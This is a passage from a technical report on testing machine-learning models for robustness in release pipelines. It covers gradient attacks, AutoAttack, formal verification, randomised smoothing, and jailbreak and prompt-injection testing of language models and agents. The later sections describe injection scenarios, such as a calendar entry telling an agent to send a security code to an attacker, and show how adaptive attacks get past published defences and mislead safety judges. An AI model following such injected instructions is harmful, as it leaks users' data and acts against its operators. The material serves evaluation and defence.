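Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack for testing robustness. One step is

*x*ᵗ⁺¹ = Π(*x*ᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*f*(*x*ᵗ), *y*)))

where α is the step size and Π is the projection. The attack runs as follows.

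1. Start from the original input or from a random point within the budget.
2. Calculate the gradient and move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the permitted range. Under an ℓ∞ budget, any value that has moved more than ε from its original goes back to the limit. Colour values must also stay on their valid scale.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, often for 100 steps or more, then start again from other random points.

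With a step size of 0.1, the first step in the linear example moves the input from (0.3, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.3), where the score is 0.1. The second moves it to (0.1, 0.4), which is outside the budget. Projection brings it back to (0.15, 0.35), the same point that FGSM reached in one step. On a deep network the two attacks usually reach different points, because the gradient changes from step to step.

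Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on individual images and found that the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. They also trained models on the attacked images, a method called adversarial training:

minimise over the weights: the average over the training data of [the maximum of *L*(*f*(*x′*), *y*) within the budget]

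Their CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. Three years later, other researchers tested the public version with a stronger set of attacks, and it kept 44%. The conjecture has held up well for adversarially trained models, but it fails for models with misleading gradients, which have caused most of the false results in the field.

### Attacks that only use queries

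Square Attack is designed for attackers who can send inputs to a model and see its scores but cannot read its weights. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels, queries the model, and keeps the change if the scores have moved towards a wrong answer. Some other query-only attacks estimate the gradient from many queries, and others need only the final label.

A factory has the model's weights, so it can usually run stronger attacks than an outsider. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows everything about the model and its defences except secrets that are easy to replace, such as a cryptographic key. A model that is robust to such an attacker is also robust to one who knows less. Query-only attacks are still worth running because they do not depend on gradients, so they can find weaknesses that gradient-based attacks miss when a model's gradients are misleading.

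### AutoAttack and robust accuracy

Projected gradient descent (PGD) needs tuning, and a poor step size can make a weak model look strong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) removes the tuning and combines four attacks into a package called AutoAttack.

| Attack | Uses gradients? | How it searches |
|---|---|---|
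| APGD-CE | Yes | PGD with an automatic step size and the usual loss |
| APGD-DLR | Yes | The same search with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong answers in turn |
| FAB | Yes | Looks for the smallest change that causes an error |
| Square Attack | No | Random search with up to 5,000 queries |

APGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving, then continues from the best point so far. Its only free parameter is the number of steps, which AutoAttack sets to 100.

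An image counts as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. This approximates the formal definition of robust accuracy. For *n* test images, with *S*(*xᵢ*) as the set of all permitted versions of image *xᵢ*,

robust accuracy = (1/*n*) Σᵢ min over *x′* in *S*(*xᵢ*) of **1**[*f*(*x′*) = *yᵢ*]

The term **1**[…] equals 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, so one wrong answer anywhere in the set makes the image count as 0. An attack tries only some of the inputs in the set, so the measured figure for a given group of images can be too high but never too low.

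Croce and colleagues demonstrate how to calculate robust accuracy using 50 CIFAR-10 images. The model classified 46 correctly before the attack. APGD-CE caused it to misclassify 19 of those, and APGD-DLR, run on the remaining 27, caused one more error. The model still classified 26 of the 50 images correctly, a robust accuracy of 52%. The same model scores 59.53% on the full test set with all four attacks. That test is stronger, so the higher score must come from the choice of images. A sampling error of seven points is ordinary with only 50 images, and a gate needs far more images.

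The main reason to use fewer images and attacks is to save compute, since each attacked image takes dozens of passes through the model. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test images and three of the four attacks. Its scores were about half a point above the official ones, which is tolerable unless a model is close to the threshold.

### How a weak attack produces a false pass

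Croce and Hein retested 49 models from published defences. In all but one case they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight.

One CIFAR-10 model had 93.52% clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 89.48% under APGD-CE, an improved form of PGD, but 0.00% under APGD-DLR. A gate that required 80% robust accuracy and used only APGD-CE would have released this model even though it had no robustness.

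The usual loss can fail in this way when a model is extremely confident. It depends on the probability that the model gives to the right answer. If that probability is very close to 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. A developer can cause this without making the model any more robust, simply by multiplying all its output scores by a large number. The decisions stay the same but the gradient disappears. The loss in APGD-DLR avoids the problem by using a ratio:

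DLR = (highest wrong score − right score) ÷ (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves this ratio unchanged. However, no single attack is always reliable. On another model, FAB found no failures, while Square Attack, which does not use gradients, cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

Attacks that need little compute are still useful at the start of a pipeline, because one successful attack is enough to show a failure. A factory can run FGSM or a short PGD attack first, reject a weak model within minutes, and save the more compute-intensive tests for the models that remain. The decision to pass a model should depend on the strongest attack available, and even then a pass is evidence of robustness rather than proof. For some models, it is possible to prove mathematically that no attack within the perturbation limit can succeed.

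### Defences that only hid their gradients

For several years, researchers kept publishing defences that other researchers soon broke. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) describes attacks that got past ten methods for detecting altered inputs. It advises against testing with FGSM alone, because most defences that caught FGSM failed against stronger attacks.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven shared a weakness because they relied on missing or misleading gradients. Their new attacks broke six of these defences completely and one partly. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training.

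Some of the defences cleaned each image before classifying it, using a step with no usable gradient. Because the cleaned image is close to the original, an attacker can run the cleaning step normally to get the model's answer, then calculate the gradient as if that step had done nothing. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to guide an attack. Other defences changed each input at random, so the gradient differed every time. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random changes. A third group of defences passed the input through so many stages of computation that the gradient shrank to nothing or became enormous. For these, they rewrote the problem in a form that avoided those stages.

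The paper lists five signs that an attack is failing because of hidden gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than a repeated-step attack.
- A query-only attack does better than one that uses the weights.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change does not always succeed.
- Random search finds failures that gradient attacks miss.
- A much larger budget does not raise the success rate.

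A pipeline can check for all five signs of hidden gradients automatically, and should hold a model for investigation if any appears. Finding none is weaker evidence that the gradients are not hidden. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it does not describe every case. *Auto-ART* (2026), a newer automated tool, detected hidden gradients in 11 of 12 configurations known to have them. With so few configurations tested, the true detection rate could be as low as 64%.

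### The testing rules that followed

Carlini and colleagues set out principles for testing a defence. Its developers should state a threat model so that tests can disprove their claim of robustness. They should then try to break the defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that defence. Running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, because the attacks' designers tuned those settings against older defences.

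In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks on them. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated. This is a problem for a software factory, which depends on automation.

Croce and colleagues are more optimistic. They think a fixed set of attacks can measure robustness accurately in most cases if the benchmark excludes models for which the attacks are likely to give misleading results. Their leaderboard therefore accepts only models that generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output every time and do not run an optimisation loop during inference. They also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. A factory could likewise run AutoAttack automatically on models that meet the three conditions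 and send anything with a randomised or unusual defence to a specialist.

### Current results

RobustBench is the main public leaderboard for these tests and covers more than 120 models. Its top entries are as follows.

| Dataset and budget | Best model, clean | Best model, robust | Ordinary model, clean | Ordinary model, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 94.78% | 0.00% |
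| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | not listed | not listed |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 76.52% | 0.00% |

"Best" here means highest robust accuracy. CIFAR-100 has small images like those in CIFAR-10 but 100 categories. The ImageNet budget is half the ℓ∞ budget for the other two. Even the best CIFAR-10 model fails on about a quarter of attacked images, and an ordinary model fails on all of them.

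The leaderboard reports the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for a model, which can be lower than the AutoAttack result. MeanSparse scores 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but the leaderboard lists it at 73.10%. On ImageNet, the two figures are 62.12% and 58.92%. MeanSparse would rank first on both lists by AutoAttack alone, but it ranks second on one and third on the other. A factory that relies only on AutoAttack should require scores a few percentage points above its threshold.

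Progress has slowed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked the 2024 leader first on CIFAR-10 in June 2026.

Robust models also lose more clean accuracy than the table suggests. The top robust CIFAR-10 model is only about one point behind the ordinary model listed beside it, but that ordinary model is far behind the best, which reaches 99.50%. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary models of the same or similar design and found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, both under ℓ∞ budgets. In a factory, a loss of that size means more errors every day in exchange for fewer under attack, which makes sense only if attacks are likely or very harmful.

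### Whether small-change budgets represent real attacks

Perturbation budgets are meant to keep an image's correct label unchanged, but sometimes they don't. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the paper behind the top CIFAR-10 model, includes a small study in which people classified AutoAttack images. They scored about 90%, because roughly one image in ten no longer fitted its original label. A model could therefore score 100% on this benchmark only by giving some wrong answers. The paper also estimates that training a model to reach human performance with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

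The budgets are too narrow for many real attacks. A sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels by a large amount, which an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 does not allow. The National Academies warn of camouflage and of attackers who alter the scene in front of a sensor. In malware detection, the size of the change hardly matters, because attackers can rewrite as much of a malicious program as they like as long as it still works.

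Robustness to one kind of change is poor evidence of robustness to another. When *Auto-ART* tested ten models under several distance measures and counted the worst result for each image, robust accuracy was 23.5 points lower on average. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists this failure to carry over among the limits of adversarial training. It concludes that no defence yet satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness across the attacks relevant to deployed systems that handle both images and text.

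Carlini and colleagues accepted in 2019 that tests that allow only small changes to an input do not match real threats well. They defended these tests by arguing that a model that fails such a test will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. That seems right for an attacker who controls the image file. It is less convincing for one who has to print a sticker and cannot set each pixel, since an attack that works on a file may not work when seen through a camera. Some attackers may also have easier options. The National Academies consider that breaking into the surrounding software and networks may be an even larger risk than attacks on the model.

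The right test depends on how the attacker reaches the model. People who upload images to a filter can edit every pixel, so AutoAttack with a small ℓ∞ budget is a reasonable first test. Testers can then add larger edits, because uploaders don't need to keep their changes invisible. For a road-sign reader, a better test would be to put printed patches on real signs and photograph them from different distances and angles. Toolkits such as HEART, built for US defence testing, make it easier to run attacks in a pipeline, but someone still has to choose the attack and the budget.

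## Mathematical guarantees for small input changes

A proof of robustness shows that no input change within a stated size limit alters the model's answer, whatever method the attacker uses, whereas a failed attack leaves open whether a better one would work. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that attacks give an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy and proofs give a lower bound. The lower bound is called certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and provably robustly. It can be below the true robust accuracy because some robust inputs may lack a proof. If a model scores 70% under attack and has a certified accuracy of 55% on the same images with the same size limit, its true robust accuracy is between 55% and 70%.

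A short calculation proves how robust the linear classifier in the previous section is to small changes in its input. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε, the lowest possible score is 0.4 − 3ε. This stays above zero for any ε below 0.4/3, or about 0.133, so changes smaller than that cannot alter the decision. The calculation covers every permitted input because increasing a given coordinate always moves the score in the same direction. In a deep network, that direction can change from one input to the next, so finding the worst case takes much more work.

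### Formal verification step by step

A formal verifier is a program that tries to prove such a property for a whole network. For example, a network might have one input *x*, between −1 and 1, two hidden units, *a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, −*x*), and a score of 1.5 − *a* − *b*.

1. **State the property.** The engineer specifies the permitted inputs and the required output. Here the score must stay above zero for every *x* from −1 to 1.
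2. **Propagate bounds.** The verifier works out the range of each unit, layer by layer. Both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, so the score is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This doesn't settle the matter, because the bound allows a negative score that no input may actually produce.
3. **Split the undecided case.** If *x* is zero or more, *b* is 0 and the score is at least 0.5. If *x* is zero or less, *a* is 0 and the score is again at least 0.5.
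4. **Return a result.** Both halves are safe, so the verifier returns a proof. If it had found an input that broke the property, it would have returned that input as a counterexample. If it had run out of time, it would have given no answer.

The bound in step 2 was too loose because it allowed *a* and *b* to equal 1 at the same time, which is impossible. Most leading tools bound each unit with straight lines, which preserves some of the connection between units. Here *a* is at most (*x* + 1)/2 and *b* is at most (1 − *x*)/2. These limits add to 1, which proves that the score is at least 0.5 without any splitting. Larger networks usually still need splits, and the number of cases can double with each undecided unit, so a network with 300 such units could have 2³⁰⁰ cases.

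*Veriphi* (2026) describes a tool that first spends up to ten seconds on two attacks, FGSM and a repeated version of it, and calculates bounds on the class scores only if both fail. It then counts an image as verified if the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class.

### What current verifiers can prove

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for these tools, runs them on cloud machines of equal cost. Each case consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track (94%) by returning a correct proof or counterexample in time. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

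Nearly a third of the cases involve sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. Without them, the winner's share falls to 91%, and the results vary widely between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit per case | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 61.5% |
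| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 80% |
| VGG16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 100% |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The VGG16 benchmark has only 18 cases, and some of them let the attacker change just one pixel. On the traffic sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved cases only by finding counterexamples, and no tool proved any sign robust. The CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks exclude images that a basic method could already verify, so verifiers would do better on a random sample of images.

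Certified accuracy on a full test set is more useful to a factory. The competition report gives figures for classifiers trained to make proofs easier, with a verification limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, one model had 83.54% clean accuracy and 66.04% certified accuracy. At 8/255, another had 57.19% clean accuracy and 35.49% certified accuracy. The best model on RobustBench has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under attack at the same 8/255 budget. The verifier timed out on only 1.34% of images for the certified 8/255 model, so missing proofs explain little of the gap between 35.49% and 73.71%. The certified model is less accurate because it was trained to be easy to verify.

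Verifiers can also have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that the organisers marked as incorrect, and the winner gave one. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, far more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so the competition had little chance of catching a false proof in those cases. The organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check, which would also suit a release gate.

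### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee without analysing the network's internals. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn an existing classifier into a smoothed one. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. Its answer cannot change if the attacker's change has an ℓ2 length below the certified radius

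*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The value *p*, which must be above 0.5, is a lower bound on the probability of the top class under noise. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 1.28, so *R* is about 0.64.

The proof uses the worst classifier consistent with the measured *p*. For that classifier, a change of length *d* lowers the top class's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ). In this example, a change of 0.3 lowers it from 90% to about 75%. A change of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, and another class could win.

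Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling. They used 100 noisy copies to identify the top class and another 100,000 to estimate its probability. If the network assigned 90,300 of those copies to that class, the lower bound on *p* would be about 0.9. They set the confidence level at 99.9%, so each certificate had at most a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Teams whose gate certifies 1,000 images should therefore allow for about one false certificate.

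On images with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, a guarantee with a radius of 0.64 covers an attacker changing one value by 163 of the usual 255 steps, or 100 values by 16 steps each. If the attacker changes every value, the guarantee covers just under 3 steps per value in a CIFAR-10 image, well short of the 8 steps in the standard ℓ∞ test, and less than half a step in a typical ImageNet input.

Smoothing works with almost any network, but the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the factory has to deploy the noise and the voting along with the model. In the original ImageNet tests, a prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier returned no answer for 12% of images. Using 10,000 copies reduced the unanswered share to 1%. An attacker can also push an input towards a tie so that the classifier gives no answer. More noise allows larger radii but lowers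 accuracy. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 reduced clean accuracy from 67% to 44%.

### Attempts to certify language models

Language models are much harder to certify. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues point out in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) that bounds loosen with every layer of a deep network, and that text has no obvious equivalent of a small change in brightness. Replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Most attempts therefore certify a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe, rather than the language model behind it.

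*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) introduced erase-and-check. Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request to get it past a safety filter. The defence removes tokens from the end one at a time, runs the filter on each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One of those versions is the original request, so the defence is certain to catch the attack if the filter recognises that request. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who rewrites the request or builds a story around it, as *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) confirms in tests with invented personas.

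Chen and colleagues apply randomised smoothing to filters. In one version, the defence hides each token with probability β before the filter reads the prompt. If the attacker changes *d* tokens, the chance that the defence hides all of them is β*ᵈ*, and in that case the filter sees the same text as before. A filter that originally flagged the prompt with probability *p* will therefore still flag it with probability at least

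*p* − (1 − β*ᵈ*)

Suppose *p* is 0.95 and the prompt counts as harmful above 0.5. If the defence hides 90% of tokens, the guarantee covers five changed tokens. If it hides half, the guarantee does not cover even one, so the filter has to recognise a harmful request from a small fraction of its words.

Another version replaces tokens at random. Chen and colleagues used it to certify a GPT-4o filter against an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the prompt. For a Llama-3-8B filter, the average was 6.41 when the attacker could change only a section at the end. These guarantees cover only a few changed tokens, while a jailbreak can easily run to hundreds.

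Kezins and colleagues verified only the last layer of each of three filters. They drew boxes around the filters' internal representations of 10,000 toxic texts and calculated the lowest score in each box, using the same reasoning as for the linear classifier above. For all three filters, some points inside the boxes had scores low enough to pass as safe. This is weaker evidence of a security hole than it sounds, because the researchers could not turn those points back into text, so there may be no prompts that correspond to them, and some boxes also contained representations of harmless texts.

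Newer work tries to extend guarantees to whole models and conversations. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, train a language model to cope with missing tokens so that smoothing does less damage to its answers. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) addresses conversations with several turns. *BEAVER* (2025) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that a model's output meets a rule. If outputs with a total probability of 0.7 meet the rule and outputs with a total of 0.1 break it, the probability of meeting the rule is between 0.7 and 0.9. These bounds are useful for checking a fixed prompt, but do not show what happens when an attacker changes it.

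### Proofs in a release pipeline

Proofs for small networks with few inputs are fast enough to run at every build. Ladner and colleagues list many aircraft collision-avoidance cases that α,β-CROWN proved in about two seconds each. With so few inputs, a proof can also cover large changes. One set of control networks in the competition has two to six inputs, and the properties cover the entire range of states the system may operate in. A bank with a small payment classifier could try to prove that changing the amount and time of a suspicious payment, within wide limits, never makes the classifier label it legitimate. ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard, covers the use of formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks.

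A factory can verify an image classifier on a sample of images. Checking 500 images with a limit of 100 seconds each takes at most 14 hours on one machine, and the gate should count a timeout as "not proved". In the original tests, smoothing took 110 seconds per ImageNet image, or about 15 hours for 500. Running these checks nightly or before a final release may therefore be more practical than running them after every code change. These methods cannot certify large language models, though a factory could certify a small filter placed in front of one.

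Retraining changes the weights, so every new version needs a new proof. The proof should also apply to the model as deployed. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) warns that a verifier can be correct in theory yet miss outputs that the network produces on real hardware, because computers round numbers and may add them in different orders. The paper reports no known verifier that avoids this problem. A factory should therefore verify the final, compressed version of a model and treat a proof with a tiny margin as doubtful.

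A certificate also doesn't show that the model's answer is right. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which would be certified everywhere but useless. At a gate, the test images have labels, so the factory can count only the certified answers that are correct. In use, there are no labels, and an image that an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate for the wrong answer.

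The most important limit is the size of the change that a certificate covers. Suppose a sticker on a stop sign covers 100 pixels and changes each of their 300 colour values by 100 steps. The ℓ2 length of that change is about 6.8, more than ten times the radius of 0.64 in the smoothing example, so the certificate does not cover it. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates of this kind are unlikely to cover rotated or shifted images, and that backdoors and model theft are separate problems. Verifiers can handle other changes that can be expressed as a range of inputs, but the ranges may be tiny. α,β-CROWN solved 99% of the cases in a VNN-COMP benchmark on camera movement, but the movements are about a hundredth of a millimetre.

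## Attack tests for language models and coding agents

Size limits on image changes, such as 8/255, do not apply to text, because an attacker can reword a harmful request completely and still ask for the same thing. In many attacks on language models, the attacker writes a new prompt rather than changing an existing input. Most prompts also have many acceptable answers, so a tester cannot just count right and wrong ones.

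### What replaces the size limit

Testers of language models start with a list of forbidden outcomes, such as the model explaining how to clone a payment card or emailing a password to a stranger. They also state which text the attacker controls and how many attempts the attacker gets. A judge, which can be a person, a program or another model, then decides whether each attempt produced the forbidden outcome. Suppose the attacker makes *k* attempts, *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, at a forbidden outcome *g*. If *f* is the model and *J* is the judge's verdict, with 1 for success, the attack works when

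*J*(*g*, *f*(*x*ᵢ)) = 1 for at least one *i* from 1 to *k*

The number of attempts does the job that ε did for images. The usual summary is

attack success rate = attempts that the judge counts as successful ÷ all attempts

In an image test, the dataset's label determines whether the model was wrong, but the score here depends on *J*, and judges also make mistakes.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

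*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by the attacker's aim. In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user, who controls the prompt and wants content that the model should refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads while working for someone else, so that the model acts against the wishes of its user or operator.

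The bank's reply-drafting model could face both jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, an employee might try to talk it into writing a phishing email. In a prompt injection, a customer might hide a line in a complaint that tells the model to put another customer's balance in its reply. Quoting a balance is a normal part of the model's work, so a model that refuses every harmful request may still follow the hidden instruction. A low jailbreak rate is therefore little evidence that a model resists injection, and a factory should report the two rates separately.

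Jailbreak tests mostly rely on a person or a model to judge the answer, because whether an answer is harmful is partly a matter of interpretation. Injection tests can often use a program instead, to check whether a particular action took place.

### One automated run

A jailbreak test of the bank's model might run as follows.

1. **Choose the goals.** The tester takes harmful requests from a public set such as HarmBench, which has 400, and adds some that matter to a bank, such as help with card fraud.
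2. **Generate the attacks.** The pipeline can replay known prompts or search for new ones. In a method called TAP, an attacker model writes several versions of a prompt, and an evaluator model scores the target's answers. The program drops the weak versions, and the attacker model rewrites the rest. Another method, GCG, uses gradients to choose tokens, so it needs the model's weights.
3. **Run the model.** The pipeline sends each attack to the release candidate, with the same standing instructions, filters and settings that it will have in use.
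4. **Judge the outputs.** The judge reads each answer beside the original goal and marks it as a success or a failure for the attacker.
5. **Compute the rate.** Suppose the tester made 10 attempts at each of 200 goals, and the judge counted 60 successes spread over 24 goals. The attack succeeded in 3% of attempts but reached 12% of its goals.

Both figures in the last step are correct, so a report has to state which one it gives and how many attempts that figure is based on.

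Several open tools automate these steps. NVIDIA's garak works like a vulnerability scanner. It sends a large library of mostly prewritten attacks, runs detectors on the answers and reports a failure rate for each type of attack. Microsoft's PyRIT is a kit for building attacks that can rewrite prompts, use an attacker model to hold a conversation over several turns, and score the results. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is a general framework for testing models. The tester supplies the tasks, the agent and the scoring method, and Inspect runs them and keeps a log. A factory could easily run garak on every build, while PyRIT is more useful to a specialist attacking a particular defence.

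### How judge errors change the score

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated judges with human labels on 596 model outputs, using the majority label from three people for each output. One judge was a classifier built for the task, and the other three were small chat models given short instructions. In the table, precision is the share of the outputs flagged by a judge that people also labelled harmful. Recall is the share of the outputs labelled harmful by people that the judge also flagged. The last column, calculated from Gao's figures, shows the attack success rate that each judge would report.

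| Judge | Precision | Recall | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The same outputs give a rate of anything from 3% to 53%. Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, which brings the classifier's 53% down to 44%, close to the human figure. However, this works only when successes are about as common as they were in Gao's sample. The classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless outputs. If an attack really succeeded in 20 of 1,000 attempts, the classifier would flag nearly all 20 and about 157 of the failures, for a reported rate of nearly 18%. Multiplying by precision would still leave almost 15%. A better estimate uses both error rates:

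true rate ≈ (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

With these numbers, the formula correctly gives 2%. But if the tester had measured the false alarm rate as 15% instead of 16%, the formula would give about 3%. For a model that resists most attacks, having people read every output the judge flags is safer.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. Its 6,642 human labels cover only outputs that a first judge had already flagged as harmful, which removes most of the obvious refusals. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, where guessing would score 50%, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% to 58% of the time on answers to undisguised requests, depending on which model wrote them. The same classifier agreed with people on 90% of Gao's outputs, so "near chance" fairly describes its performance only on hard cases. Those cases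 matter most at a gate, because flat refusals are easy to recognise without a classifier.

Judge errors inflate measured success rates most for attacks that draw many answers from a model, since each extra answer is another chance for the judge to mistake a failed attack for a successful one. In one comparison, an attack of this type had the highest success rate before correction for judge errors and the lowest after. Using several judges did not solve the problem because they sometimes agreed on the wrong verdict.

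Judges are also easy to mislead. When Gao put a one-sentence refusal before harmful text, the chat models changed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts. The classifier changed fewer than 1%, but an attack that used its weights fooled it in 21 of 30 cases. Gao tested only small open models and did not tune their instructions, so a larger judge may do better. A factory can check its judge against human labels on a few hundred outputs from its own tests.

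### Agents and AgentDojo

An agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by sending emails or running commands. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four settings (an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank) with 97 ordinary tasks, which it pairs with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. For instance, a user might ask how many appointments she has today, while a calendar entry contains an instruction to send her security code to an attacker.

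After each run, a program inspects the mailbox, bank account or other simulated data to see what changed. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They report three measures:

benign utility = tasks completed with no attack present ÷ all tasks

utility under attack = security cases in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects ÷ all security cases

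attack success rate = security cases in which the attacker reaches the goal ÷ all security cases

The attack success rate means little without the other two figures, because an agent that never does anything has a rate of zero. In the 2024 tests, more capable models were often easier to attack, partly because weak models also failed to carry out the attacker's instructions.

An agent could score well on AgentDojo by ignoring every instruction it finds in outside material, but a coding agent has to follow some of them, such as a project's setup guide. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks involving shopping, daily life and GitHub, and includes some helpful third-party instructions.

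Recent models resist injection much better than those of 2024, although the results vary with the setting. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 found no successful injections in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive coding attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest rate so far on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September 2026 models, notes a further improvement. Most of these figures come from the developer's own tests, and a factory's agent will have different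 tools and instructions.

### Why replaying a fixed list is not enough

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks bypassed all 12 defences, with success rates above 90% for most of them.

In each attack, the attacker repeatedly proposes a batch of prompts, scores the results and uses the most promising prompts to produce the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran versions based on gradients, on reinforcement learning (which trains the attacker model as it goes) and on a search in which a language model keeps modifying the best prompts so far. They also checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks had not merely fooled the scoring.

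Some of the defences add instructions to the prompt. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. AgentDojo's fixed attacks got past these defences as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search did so more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the search. The search also beat three separate filters more than 90% of the time and a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

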